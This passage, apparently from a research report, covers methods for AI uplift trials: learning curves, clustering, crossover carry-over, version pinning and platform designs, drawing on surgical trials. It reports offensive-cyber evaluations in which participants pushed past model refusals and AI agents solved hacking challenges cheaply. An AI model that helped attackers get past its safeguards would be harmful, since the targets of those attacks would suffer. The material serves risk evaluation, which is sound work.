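Here T is the time a person takes on their nth attempt, a is the time that practice cannot remove, b is the extra time on the first attempt, and c determines how fast that extra time shrinks. The table uses invented values, with c = 0.5 throughout. People without AI have a = 40 minutes and b = 60 minutes. One AI tool is hard to learn but saves time in the long run (a = 30, b = 90), and another is easy to learn but saves no time in the long run (a = 40, b = 20).

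| Attempt | Without AI | Hard-to-learn AI tool | Easy-to-learn AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 min | 120 min | 60 min |
| 4th | 70 min | 75 min | 50 min |
| 9th | 60 min | 60 min | 47 min |
| 25th | 52 min | 48 min | 44 min |
| 100th | 46 min | 39 min | 42 min |

Researchers will conclude that the hard-to-learn tool slows people down if they compare fourth attempts, but that it speeds people up if they compare 25th attempts. The easy-to-learn tool's advantage instead shrinks with practice, from 40 minutes to four. A long trial could miss that early advantage, which might be what matters to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

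Recording every attempt, not just the last, lets researchers see where each arm is on the learning curve. Hong and colleagues did this at Active Site and found that the AI arm needed fewer attempts to succeed at cell culture.

### Minimum experience and fitted curves

The simplest remedy in surgery is to require surgeons to perform a minimum number of operations before joining a trial. Ramsay and colleagues cite one trial of keyhole hernia repair that required ten and another study whose surgeons did 50 first. Neither gave a reason for its number.

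Any such number is likely to be too low. In *Robotic-assisted minimally invasive Ivor Lewis esophagectomy*, a study of surgery on the gullet, the median operation took 488 minutes in each hospital's first 15 cases and 349 minutes after more than 60. *Learning curve analysis across three surgical eras in Ivor Lewis esophagectomy* cites US data in which surgeons were still getting faster after 100 cases.

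Waiting until everyone has finished learning can make randomisation harder. Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples (2016), in *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, warn that surgeons may lose equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better that makes it acceptable to randomise patients. METR had a similar problem when its experienced AI users increasingly refused to work without the tool.

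Researchers can instead start early, fit a learning curve to the data and allow for it in the analysis. Ramsay and colleagues tried this with 27 surgeons from the hernia trial. Their model predicted 70.5 minutes for a surgeon's first recorded operation and 49.1 minutes for the 200th. When they counted only the operations inside the trial, the predicted time for the 200th fell to 44.1 minutes. The surgeons had also been operating on patients outside the trial, so leaving those operations out overstated how much they learned from each trial operation. Uncounted chatbot use at home would cause the same error in an uplift trial.

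Speed can also be a poor measure of skill. The hernia surgeons got faster, but the share of patients with complications after a week did not fall detectably. Ramsay and colleagues note that rare yes-or-no outcomes are often the best measures of performance and the hardest to fit a curve to. Active Site's main outcome was of this kind, with nine successes among 153 people.

An average learning curve can also mislead, because it can rise steadily even when nobody improves gradually. Suppose each of ten participants fails at a task until they work out how to do it, and then always succeeds. If one more participant works it out each day, the average success rate rises by ten percentage points a day. Multilevel models avoid some of this problem by estimating a starting level and a rate of learning for each person, but they need several attempts from each of 20 or more people.

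Surgical researchers have rarely fitted such curves to trial data. *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies* (Ramsay, Grant and colleagues, 2000) found 272 studies that formally assessed a learning curve, only six of which used data from a randomised trial. *Systematic review of learning curves in robot‐assisted surgery* (Soomro, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found 49 studies based on patient data, all of them observational.

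### Trials that use only experts

Another approach, the expertise-based trial, avoids asking surgeons to perform operations they don't know well. Researchers randomly assign each patient to a specialist in one of the two operations, and each surgeon performs only the operation they specialise in.

Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues (2005), in *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, argue that ordinary surgical trials favour whichever operation the participating surgeons know better. In their example, specialists in operation A treat 70% of the patients in both groups, and specialists in operation B treat the other 30%. Suppose the operations are equally good, and every surgeon succeeds 80% of the time with their own operation and 60% with the other.

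- Operation A: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%
- Operation B: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66%

Operation A looks eight points better only because more of the surgeons know it.

To see whether this happens in practice, Devereaux and colleagues surveyed surgeons in a trial of two ways to fix a broken shin bone with a metal nail. In one, the surgeon first widens the canal inside the bone (reaming). In the year before joining, the median surgeon had done 12 operations with reaming and two without. Of those who answered, 87% had believed beforehand that reaming was better. Surgeons switched to reaming for 40 of the 498 patients assigned to go without it, but made the opposite switch for only five of the 510 assigned to it. An expertise-based trial would probably have reduced such switching, since each surgeon would have done the operation they preferred.

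Expertise-based trials have drawbacks. Patients may not want a surgeon they have never met, which was one reason a heart surgery trial struggled to recruit, according to *Recruitment challenges in surgical trials* (Pike, Angelini and colleagues, 2013). The specialists in one operation may also be better surgeons than the specialists in the other, and nobody has settled how much experience makes an expert. *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 such trials, only 12 of which stated what qualified people to deliver each treatment. But the review also found that a median of 92% of patients received the full treatment they were assigned, and that the trials that reported a recruitment target usually met it.

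Uplift trials can have the same imbalance in expertise. In 2023, most volunteers knew search engines better than chatbots, which would have favoured the control arm. Students recruited today may have more practice asking a chatbot than searching scientific papers, which would favour the AI arm.

An expertise-based design is hard to apply to an uplift trial, however, because the participant is more like the surgeon than the patient. Researchers can't randomly assign a novice to have years of experience. They could randomly assign problems to specialists in using AI or in searching the literature, or randomly assign each novice a helper of one kind or the other. That would show what a group could achieve by recruiting an AI specialist, but not what novices gain from getting access to AI themselves. Devereaux and colleagues similarly caution that surgeons can't expect better results from switching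 to the winning operation unless they first acquire the experts' skill.

### When results come in clusters

Patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results, so 20 patients of one surgeon provide less information than 20 patients of 20 surgeons. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between surgeons. In the hernia data, it was 0.24 to 0.29 for operating time and 0.05 to 0.09 for complications. With m patients per surgeon, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by:

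1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose an uplift trial compares AI with human tutors, and five tutors teach 20 people each. If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, and the 100 people in the tutor arm provide as much information as 51 independent people. If ρ is 0.25, they provide as much as 17. Expertise-based trials are especially vulnerable to this clustering because each surgeon works in only one arm, so a good surgeon's patients all count in favour of one operation. Only two of the 43 trials that Cook and colleagues reviewed adjusted their analysis for clustering.

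When participants work alone with a chatbot there is no surgeon or tutor, but clustering can still arise in several ways:

- **Several tasks per person.** Ten people in the study by Zhang and colleagues did many tasks over two months, but many answers from ten people still show little about how much the benefit of AI varies from person to person.
- **Teams.** Five teams of three provide closer to five independent results than 15.
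- **Rooms.** At Active Site, the two arms worked in separate rooms for all 39 sessions. If a trick had spread between benches or a machine had been unreliable in one room, it could have affected much of one arm, and no analysis could fully separate that from the effect of AI.

Using one AI model for a whole arm is like having one surgeon perform every operation in that arm. If the model gives everyone the same wrong advice, many participants will fail together. Those failures are part of that model's effect, but even a trial with 1,000 participants provides evidence about only that model. A claim about AI in general would require testing several models.

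### The crossover problem

In a two-period crossover trial, each participant works once with AI and once without, and half of them start with each. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation due to ability, so the trial needs fewer participants. If a person's two results have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many people as an ordinary trial. For example, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 145 people instead of 580.

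The saving is only worthwhile if the first period doesn't affect results in the second. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and people who have used it still succeed 28% of the time when they later work without it.

| Order | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| AI second | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Average | | | 16 points |

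The trial estimates an effect of 16 points when the true effect is 20, because the people who had AI first learned from it, so their later work without AI is not a fair comparison. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

Ordinary practice at the task does not cause this error. If practice adds 5 points to everyone's second period, the two differences become 7 and 25, and the average is still 16. In general, if T is the effect of AI, P the gain from practice and K the carry-over:

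((T − P − K) + (T + P)) ÷ 2 = T − K/2

Practice cancels out because half of the people start with each condition. Carry-over does not, because it affects only those who had AI first.

Drug trials handle carry-over with a washout, a break long enough for the first drug to leave the body. A break does not clear knowledge in the same way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3%. On another unaided test about a week later, they scored 3.9 points above a control average of 50.0%. Both groups had spent the same time learning on average, so longer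 study does not explain the gap. Forgetting may have shrunk the benefit, but a week's washout would not have removed it.

Carry-over can also be negative. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. They also cite a study of patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting assistant improved later unaided work among senior lawyers but not junior ones. If previous AI use lowered later success by 8 points, the crossover in the example would give an uplift estimate of 24 points instead of 20, so researchers can't assume that a crossover understates uplift.

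### Three ways around carry-over

Keeping each participant in one arm for the whole trial is the safest solution, and probably the only reasonable one for a long laboratory task. It requires more participants, but it prevents anyone's experience with AI from affecting their later work without it. Researchers who have already run a crossover can get the same protection by analysing only the first period, which gives the correct 20 points in the example but discards half the data.

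Using a different topic for the second task reduces carry-over because facts learned during the first will help less, but general skills will still transfer. The tasks must also be similar in difficulty, or researchers must randomise which one each person does with AI. METR randomly assigned individual programming tasks, which resembles a crossover with many short periods. A developer could learn something about a project from AI on Monday and use it unaided on Tuesday. The risk seems greater for the ten people in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who switched repeatedly between conditions while working on related biology. Most of that study's coding participants did only one task each, so carry-over could hardly have affected them.

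Researchers can measure carry-over by adding a final test without AI. They keep the arms separate during the main task, then give everyone the same new task without AI. If the AI arm leads by 40% to 20% on the main task and by 28% to 20% on a similar final one, about 8 points of its 20-point lead would remain after people lost access. This result would help a developer decide whether to release a model, because the developer can later withdraw the model but not what people have learned from it. However, losing the tool may disappoint people in the AI arm and reduce their effort, in which case the arm's lead on the final test would understate how much they had learned.

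Researchers could also randomly assign half of each arm to do the final task with AI. If people from the original AI arm did better than the others in this group, their lead would reflect their practice with the tool as well as their knowledge of the task.

### Skill at using AI

One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can allow for differences in AI skill before the trial by training participants, recruiting skilled users or stratifying, which means randomising separately within groups of similar skill.

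Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course before randomisation, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials provide stronger and more frequent training. Training sessions after assignment should probably be for the AI arm only, since control participants would not need them. The trial would then estimate the effect of AI access plus continuing support.

Recruiting skilled AI users is quicker than training them, and they better represent an attacker who has used AI for years. Researchers must require the same skill in both arms, or they will compare different kinds of people. Skilled users may also know more about computers or science, so the result would not show what novices could do after a course on AI. They are also the most likely to refuse to work without AI.

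*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI skill and subject expertise before randomisation and stratifying on both. Stratifying gives each arm a similar number of skilled users, which makes it easier to compare uplift between skilled and unskilled people but does not make the comparison precise. The guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself, so a trial that needs 580 people to test for uplift would need about 2,300 to test whether uplift differs by skill.

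A practical test of AI skill seems better than asking how often people use chatbots. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. Access improved average performance, but gains varied widely. Students' ability to draw out, filter and verify the model's answers predicted who gained most, but their grades and prior knowledge did not.

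The laboratory evidence is less clear. At Active Site, previous experience with AI did not detectably change its effect on cell culture (P = 0.12). Within the AI arm, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), so heavier use could have helped considerably or done some harm. The trial was too small to settle the question, and all participants had taken the course, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

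How people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. Contractor and Reyes examined chat logs and found that 61% of AI users treated it mainly as a tutor, 9% had it write for them, and 27% did both. A week later, the students who had only delegated did worse than the other two groups on every unaided measure. But students chose how to use AI, and the group that only delegated probably had fewer than ten people.

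None of these three studies randomly assigned people to receive AI training, so they can't show how much training would raise uplift. Anand recommends short courses, but the experiment tested a different kind of help, a set of concept maps, which made results less uneven. A trial could measure the effect of training by randomly giving half of its AI arm a short course and the other half a longer one. With 100 people in that arm and a 30% success rate after the short course, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit only if the longer course raised success to about 57%. Researchers would therefore do better to test training first on short computer-based tasks, where they can afford many more participants, and then use the best course in the laboratory.

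## How can a trial keep up with AI tools that change while it runs?

In a trial that lasts for months, the AI system may change along with the people using it. The provider may release a new version or alter the current one without telling anyone. By the time the researchers publish, the public may have much better tools. This happened to a hacking trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), which wanted to know how much AI helps non-expert attackers.

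### A hacking trial and its retest

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 157 people, half to work with AI and half without it. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack. The challenges involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI arm used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest dating from August 2025.

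Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates for chain completion were not statistically significant. If, hypothetically, each arm had 40 novices and 30% of the controls succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for an 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. With as many technical participants, the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The results are therefore only weak evidence that AI helps novices more than technical participants.

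Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A difference in motivation could come from encouragement in the AI arm or discouragement in the control arm, as could the AI arm's lead in the early steps at Active Site.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people to finish, including their times would make the tools look less useful than they were.

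Half of the participants in the AI arm met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what people could do with models whose safeguards were at least partly working.

RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, it published a retest by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer and act on the results, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process hung.

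### What the retest does and does not overturn

The harder challenges stayed out of novices' reach for only months after the trial, so its results were a poor forecast of what novices could do later. Its estimate of how much the 2025 chatbots helped people still stands, because the retest did not involve those chatbots.

The retest also provides no new estimate of uplift, because it had no control group and no novices. Between the two studies, the models improved, agents replaced chatbots, and RAND's researchers took the participants' place, so nobody can tell from these results how much each change contributed.

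The missing control group matters less for the harder challenges. Suppose 2% of novices solve one without AI, and 70% can install and run an agent that always solves it. The uplift is 68 points, and it would still be 60 if the rate without AI had risen to 10% since the original trial. The important unknown is how many novices can install and run the agent, which a new trial could measure. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical users may find installing Claude Code daunting. The old control rate is less reliable for the easiest chain, because the rate has more room to change when more people can do the task unaided.

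In at least one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This resembles the carry-over that affects people who switch between conditions, but with agents, researchers can remove it completely by restoring the target before each run. The targets had no defenders, so neither study shows how often a real attack would succeed.

### Changes in one arm or in both

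Some changes reach both arms. If a search engine starts to show better tutorials, everyone can use them, so a comparison between people working at the same time remains fair. But the trial then measures uplift over a better internet than the one it started with.

Other changes reach only the AI arm. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI, 30% with an older model and 40% with its successor. If the successor replaces the older model when half of the participants have finished, 35% of the AI arm succeeds. The measured uplift is then 15 points, but the true uplift is 10 points for the older model and 20 for its successor. Paskov and colleagues note that the comparison may still be valid if the change reaches everyone in the arm alike, but the trial then estimates the effect of a changing system over a particular period. The problem is bigger if a provider updates some accounts before others,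 because people in the same arm then receive different treatments on the same day.

When participants do tasks in a set order, researchers can also mistake the effect of an update for a difference between tasks. A better model that arrives in week five of an eight-week trial helps only with the later tasks, which could make AI seem most useful for those tasks. New models reached Active Site's participants only in the last weeks, and Hong and colleagues let people switch between models freely, so their result applies to a changing set of tools.

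Control participants' abilities also change from one trial to the next. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that even the same group of people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with language models. Later control groups may know more because they have learned from chatbots, or they may be less skilled if the most capable people refuse to work without AI.

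### Keeping the version fixed

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends version pinning, which means using one fixed version of a model throughout a trial. A provider can give successive versions the same product name, so researchers need access to a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the model from one point in time.

Even a snapshot fixes only part of what people use. The provider may also add hidden instructions, safety filters and tools such as web search, and can change any of them. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that when their team began designing a study, public models could run code and install programming tools. Later, the team saw many more refusals from the "same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier snapshot.

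Providers have good reasons to alter a model they have agreed to keep fixed. If people find a way around a safety filter, the provider can't leave the gap open for a trial without also leaving it open to attackers. It may also want to retire old versions to free up computers for new ones. Misuse trials are especially vulnerable to such changes because their participants ask the questions that safety filters are meant to block.

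Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and give each configuration its own identifier, covering the filters and instructions as well as the model. Providers could also host snapshots in a secure research environment, where changes to the public service would not affect them. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers control the whole configuration, but developers do not release every model in a form that allows this.

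Researchers can check for unannounced changes by asking the model the same questions every day. Suppose it refuses 5 of 50 test questions in the first week and 15 of 50 in the fifth. Chance would rarely produce a rise this large, so the researchers should ask the provider what changed. They can compare the arms separately before and after the change, using control participants from the same weeks. The protocol should say in advance how large a change would trigger this analysis and whether recruitment would pause.

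Pinning model versions keeps the treatment constant, but the models still become outdated. The newest models in RAND's trial were about nine months old when the results came out. Pinning is the right choice for measuring what a particular model adds. If the estimand is the effect of access to the best tools available, the trial has to let participants use new versions.

### How surgical researchers test devices that keep changing

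Surgeons had this problem in the 1990s with stent grafts, fabric tubes that reinforce a bulging aorta from the inside. Surgeons first reported using them in 1991, and new designs soon followed almost monthly. This made the dilemma of Buxton's law worse, because an early trial might test a device that nobody would use by the time the trial ended. In *Trials and fast changing technologies* (2000), Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues argued against waiting and proposed "tracker" trials that start early and follow the technology as it develops.

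Cook (2009), a paper on the challenges of designing, conducting and analysing surgical trials, describes the tracker trial, in which researchers randomise patients from an early stage and change the randomisation when a new version or option appears. The analysis tracks which version each patient received. Once the technology stabilises, the researchers can continue with a conventional large trial.

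An uplift trial could start by assigning people to the internet alone or to model A. When model B comes out, the trial could assign new participants to the internet alone, model A or model B, and later drop model A. The laboratory, tasks, staff and ethical approval would already be in place, which would save a lot of time.

There is little evidence that the design works in practice. Cook reports that British trials of stent grafts adopted some of its features, but that nobody had run a full tracker trial by 2009. The design's final stage also assumes that the technology has stabilised, which may never happen with AI. In about eight months, RAND's harder challenges went from nearly impossible for people with chatbots to less than an hour's work for an agent.

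Early results are also easy to dismiss. Cook describes a trial in which a newer operation for stomach cancer caused more complications than the standard one. Critics replied that the surgeons were still learning the newer operation. Critics of an uplift trial can similarly dismiss a null result by saying that the next model will be better. A tracker trial can test that claim by adding the next model.

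Surgical researchers also use a framework called IDEAL, which matches the type of study to how settled a technique is. The table lists its stages and a possible counterpart for each in uplift research.

| Stage | In surgery | In uplift research |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | First use in one or a few patients | Researchers try the task with a new model |
| Development | A small series of patients while the technique is still changing | A few volunteers test the task, tools and training |
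| Exploration (or evaluation) | More surgeons and patients, sometimes with a pilot randomised trial | A small randomised group uses the newest model |
| Assessment | A full randomised trial | A full trial with a pinned version |
| Long-term study | Years of follow-up and records of routine use | Records of real misuse, with repeat tests as tools improve |

Studies from different stages can run side by side. *Methods for evaluating innovative surgery* (Blazeby, Berrisford and colleagues, 2015) describes a pilot trial, ROMIO, that compared two standard techniques and randomised a further group of patients to a technique that was still evolving. The researchers would use what they learned from this group to help design the main trial.

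Of the ideas from surgery, this one seems the most practical for a laboratory trial. Most participants would use either the internet alone or a pinned model, and the main analysis would compare those two groups. A smaller randomised group would always have the newest model. That group would be too small to measure uplift precisely, but it could reveal a jump as large as the one RAND found.

### Shared controls and old controls

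A platform trial tests several treatments under one protocol, with a shared control arm, and researchers can add or drop treatments while it runs. The best-known example is RECOVERY, a British trial of drugs for patients in hospital with COVID-19. It compared each drug with usual care, which changed during the trial. After RECOVERY found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, doctors began giving it routinely, so the trial tested later drugs mostly in patients who were already taking a steroid.

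Testing several models against one shared control arm takes fewer participants than running separate trials. Suppose researchers want to test three models, each of which might raise the success rate from 30% to 45%. A trial needs about 160 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, so three separate trials would need 960 people, while one trial with a shared control arm would need 640. But if people in the shared control arm get discouraged and perform worse, that inflates the measured uplift of all three models, though not the differences between them.

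Surgery offers little guidance on running adaptive trials, which researchers can change according to rules they set in advance. *Adaptive clinical trials in surgery* found only six published surgical trials of this kind in a search up to October 2023, and all six compared just two treatments.

A platform trial's main statistical risk comes from including control participants who took part months before a new model joined. Including these people, called non-concurrent controls, makes the trial look larger, but they could not have been assigned to the new model. If control participants do better in the second half of the year, for example, including those from the first half could exaggerate the uplift from a model added later.

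| Group | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 30% |
| Older model, pinned | 28% | 38% |
| New model | Not yet available | 45% |

Comparing the new model's users with only the old controls would give an uplift of 45 − 20 = 25 points. Comparing them with controls who took part at the same time gives the correct figure, 45 − 30 = 15 points. Combining both control groups in equal numbers gives a control rate of 25% and an uplift of 20 points, which is still too high. The larger sample would also narrow the confidence interval around this overestimate.

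The error would be in the opposite direction if the control rate had fallen. It would matter less if the effect were enormous, so the lack of new controls does not seriously weaken RAND's conclusion about its harder challenges.

Analysts can try to adjust the old control group's results using a treatment that was tested in both periods. In this example, the older model's success rate rose by 10 points, from 28% to 38%. If conditions improved by the same amount for everyone, the old controls would have succeeded 30% of the time in the second period, and the corrected uplift is 15 points. But if better online guides mainly help people without AI, the older model's rate might rise by only 4 points. The analysts would then estimate the control rate at 24% and the uplift at 21 points, although the true uplift is still 15.

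The correction also fails if the older model has changed. For example, a stricter safety filter would lower its users' success rate and make conditions seem to have improved less than they did. So a trial that adds new versions still needs to keep each one unchanged while it is in use. The safest plan is to keep recruiting control participants for as long as the trial adds new models, and to base the main result only on people who could have been assigned to either group.

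The same rule applies if some participants are eligible for only some arms. In STARS, a trial of three operations for hip fracture, surgeons could randomise their patients among all three or between just two. An uplift trial might keep some volunteers out of the arm with an unguarded model for security reasons. Those volunteers could still help compare the other arms, but researchers should not use them as controls for the unguarded model.

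### A regular series of trials

Luca Righetti, writing for METR about the Active Site trial, proposes running in-depth trials about every six months. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Running a trial for every release would therefore be impractical. Under this proposal, companies would keep testing each model with benchmarks, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were a good guide to what people can do.

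The proposal relies on companies being able to reverse their decisions. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. Righetti acknowledges this, and adds that the approach also fails if the risk between trials is intolerably high or the trials are too far apart.

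Six months between trials may be too long for hacking, given how much changed in about eight months. Publication adds to the delay, since the Active Site results came out about six months after the last session and RAND's about four months after data collection ended. If a trial ended every six months and its results took another six to publish, the latest published result would be from a trial that ended 6 to 12 months earlier. Faster reporting may therefore help as much as more frequent trials. Researchers could give developers and governments the main result within weeks if they write and test their analysis code before the trial ends.

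Righetti argues that finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while he puts the cost of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on new models, but models beat most of these tests within months. He also says that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants. That is true in practical terms, but each model still needs enough users. If Active Site had split its 77-person AI arm among three models, each would have had about 26 users, and the trial was already likely to miss a doubling of the odds of success without that split.

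If decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests running a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. This would be a platform trial, and its speed would depend on recruitment. If researchers recruited ten people per arm each month, they would need 16 months to reach the 160 per arm in the earlier example, and several newer models would probably be available by then. For a short hacking task, if they could recruit 100 people per arm each month, they would need less than two months. Continuous trials therefore seem feasible for hacking and planning tasks but not for laboratory tasks that take weeks.

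Existing events could provide some of the same evidence more cheaply. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in which human-only teams and teams using AI agents competed on the same 36 challenges. Among teams that tried at least one challenge, about 73% of the 120 AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The two groups competed at the same time, so drift can't explain the gap. But teams registered as one type or the other rather than being randomly assigned, so the gap could reflect differences in skill.

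An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using phased product launches, since companies often give a new tool to some customers before others. If a company chose the first group at random, the customers still waiting would serve as concurrent controls for each launch. But ordinary customers don't attempt misuse tasks, so this would work only for harmless tasks that require similar skills.

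### Benchmarks and agents between trials

Calibrating a benchmark means measuring how much uplift corresponds to a given score, so that researchers can estimate a new model's uplift without running another trial. Suppose a model that scores 40% on a benchmark gives 5 points of uplift in one trial, and a model that scores 60% gives 10 points in the next. A straight line through those results predicts 15 points for a model that scores 80%. If each trial's estimate has a margin of error of 12 points, the prediction's margin of error is about 27 points, even if the relationship is linear. A useful calibration would need many trials, or much larger ones.

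Benchmarks can also reach their ceiling. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, says that this OpenAI model averaged 100% on individual challenges in both network attack and vulnerability research, up from its predecessor's 94% and 85%. Those two sets of challenges can't detect further improvement, but a third, on evading detection, still can, because the new model scored 52% on it and the old one 51%. High scores don't guarantee uplift. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet a few months later Active Site found no clear effect of AI on its core laboratory sequence.

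Testing AI agents without human participants is faster and avoids every bias that comes from participants knowing their group, such as losing motivation because they lack the tool. Researchers can also give the same test to every new model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack and the other a 7-step attack. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the agents' computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Researchers therefore need to report the computing budget with any agent result, just as they need to report how much time people had in a human trial.

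Harder tests can also become outdated quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted attack route, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, which would make tests more realistic but also more expensive and dependent on the defenders' skill.

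An agent's success shows what a tool can do, but people may get less out of it, as the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often did. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which involved 41 participants at a live hacking event, also compares AI-assisted people with agents on the same tasks. If an uplift trial includes such a comparison, researchers can rerun the agent tests whenever a new model comes out and start a new human trial when the results change substantially.

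RAND's retest would have triggered a new trial under this rule. That trial would be most useful for measuring how many novices can get an agent working, since the agent now solves the challenges in less than an hour. In laboratory biology, an agent working on a computer can repeat only the planning steps, so measuring uplift at the bench will still require people.

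## What can a small or null result rule out?

In a safety trial, missing a real effect is the more serious error, because a developer that sees no clear uplift may release a model with weaker safeguards. Drug researchers usually worry more about exaggerating an effect, because patients might then take a drug that doesn't work. The precautions used in medical trials are mostly meant to prevent exaggeration, and some of them make a missed effect more likely.

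*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could set bad precedents. With 290 people per arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual threshold, but only about a 50% chance at the stricter one. It also recommends planning for the stricter threshold, which would take about 985 people in total instead of 580 to keep the 80% chance. Researchers who can't recruit that many will miss real effects more often. Intention-to-treat analysis can also miss real effects, because people in the control group who secretly use AI still count as controls, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

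Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can lead to needlessly burdensome rules as well as false confidence. Suppose a missed danger would do ten times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards. A developer should then add the safeguards whenever the probability of danger, p, satisfies 10p > 1 − p, or p above about 9%. A trial result can fall well short of statistical significance and still leave p above that threshold.

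### The direction of each bias

| What happens | Likely effect on measured uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control participants lose heart | Too high | The control arm does worse than people who were never denied AI |
| Control participants compete with the AI arm | Too low | The control arm does better than it otherwise would |
| Keen AI users refuse to join | Probably too low | The people who expect to gain most are missing |
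| Control participants use AI | Usually too low | The arms become more alike |
| The AI arm uses the tool unskilfully | Too low for a practised attacker | Participants get less from the model than they could |
| The model refuses requests | Too low for an attacker who gets past the safeguards | Participants get less help than the model could give |

Demoralisation, rivalry and contamination distort the comparison between the arms. Missing volunteers, unskilled use and model refusals can make the estimate too low for a skilled attacker with an unguarded model, even if it is correct for the people and model in the trial.

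Each bias matters more in some trials than in others. Half of the participants in the AI arm of RAND's hacking trial encountered refusals, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their AI-assisted novices showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Unskilled use probably mattered more in their study. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some rejected good advice.

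These biases would cancel out only by coincidence. Suppose the true uplift for a skilled attacker is 10 points. Unskilled use lowers the measured uplift by 3 points, refusals by 2 and contamination by 1, while demoralisation raises it by 4. The trial then measures an uplift of 8 points, or 5 if demoralisation adds only 1. The result is correct only if demoralisation adds exactly 6.

### Keeping AI out of the control arm

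Researchers can block AI, monitor its use or ask participants about it afterwards. Blocking works best in a supervised room with devices that the researchers control, as at Active Site. It is much harder online, where a participant can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) disabled copying and pasting in a survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and data quality fell.

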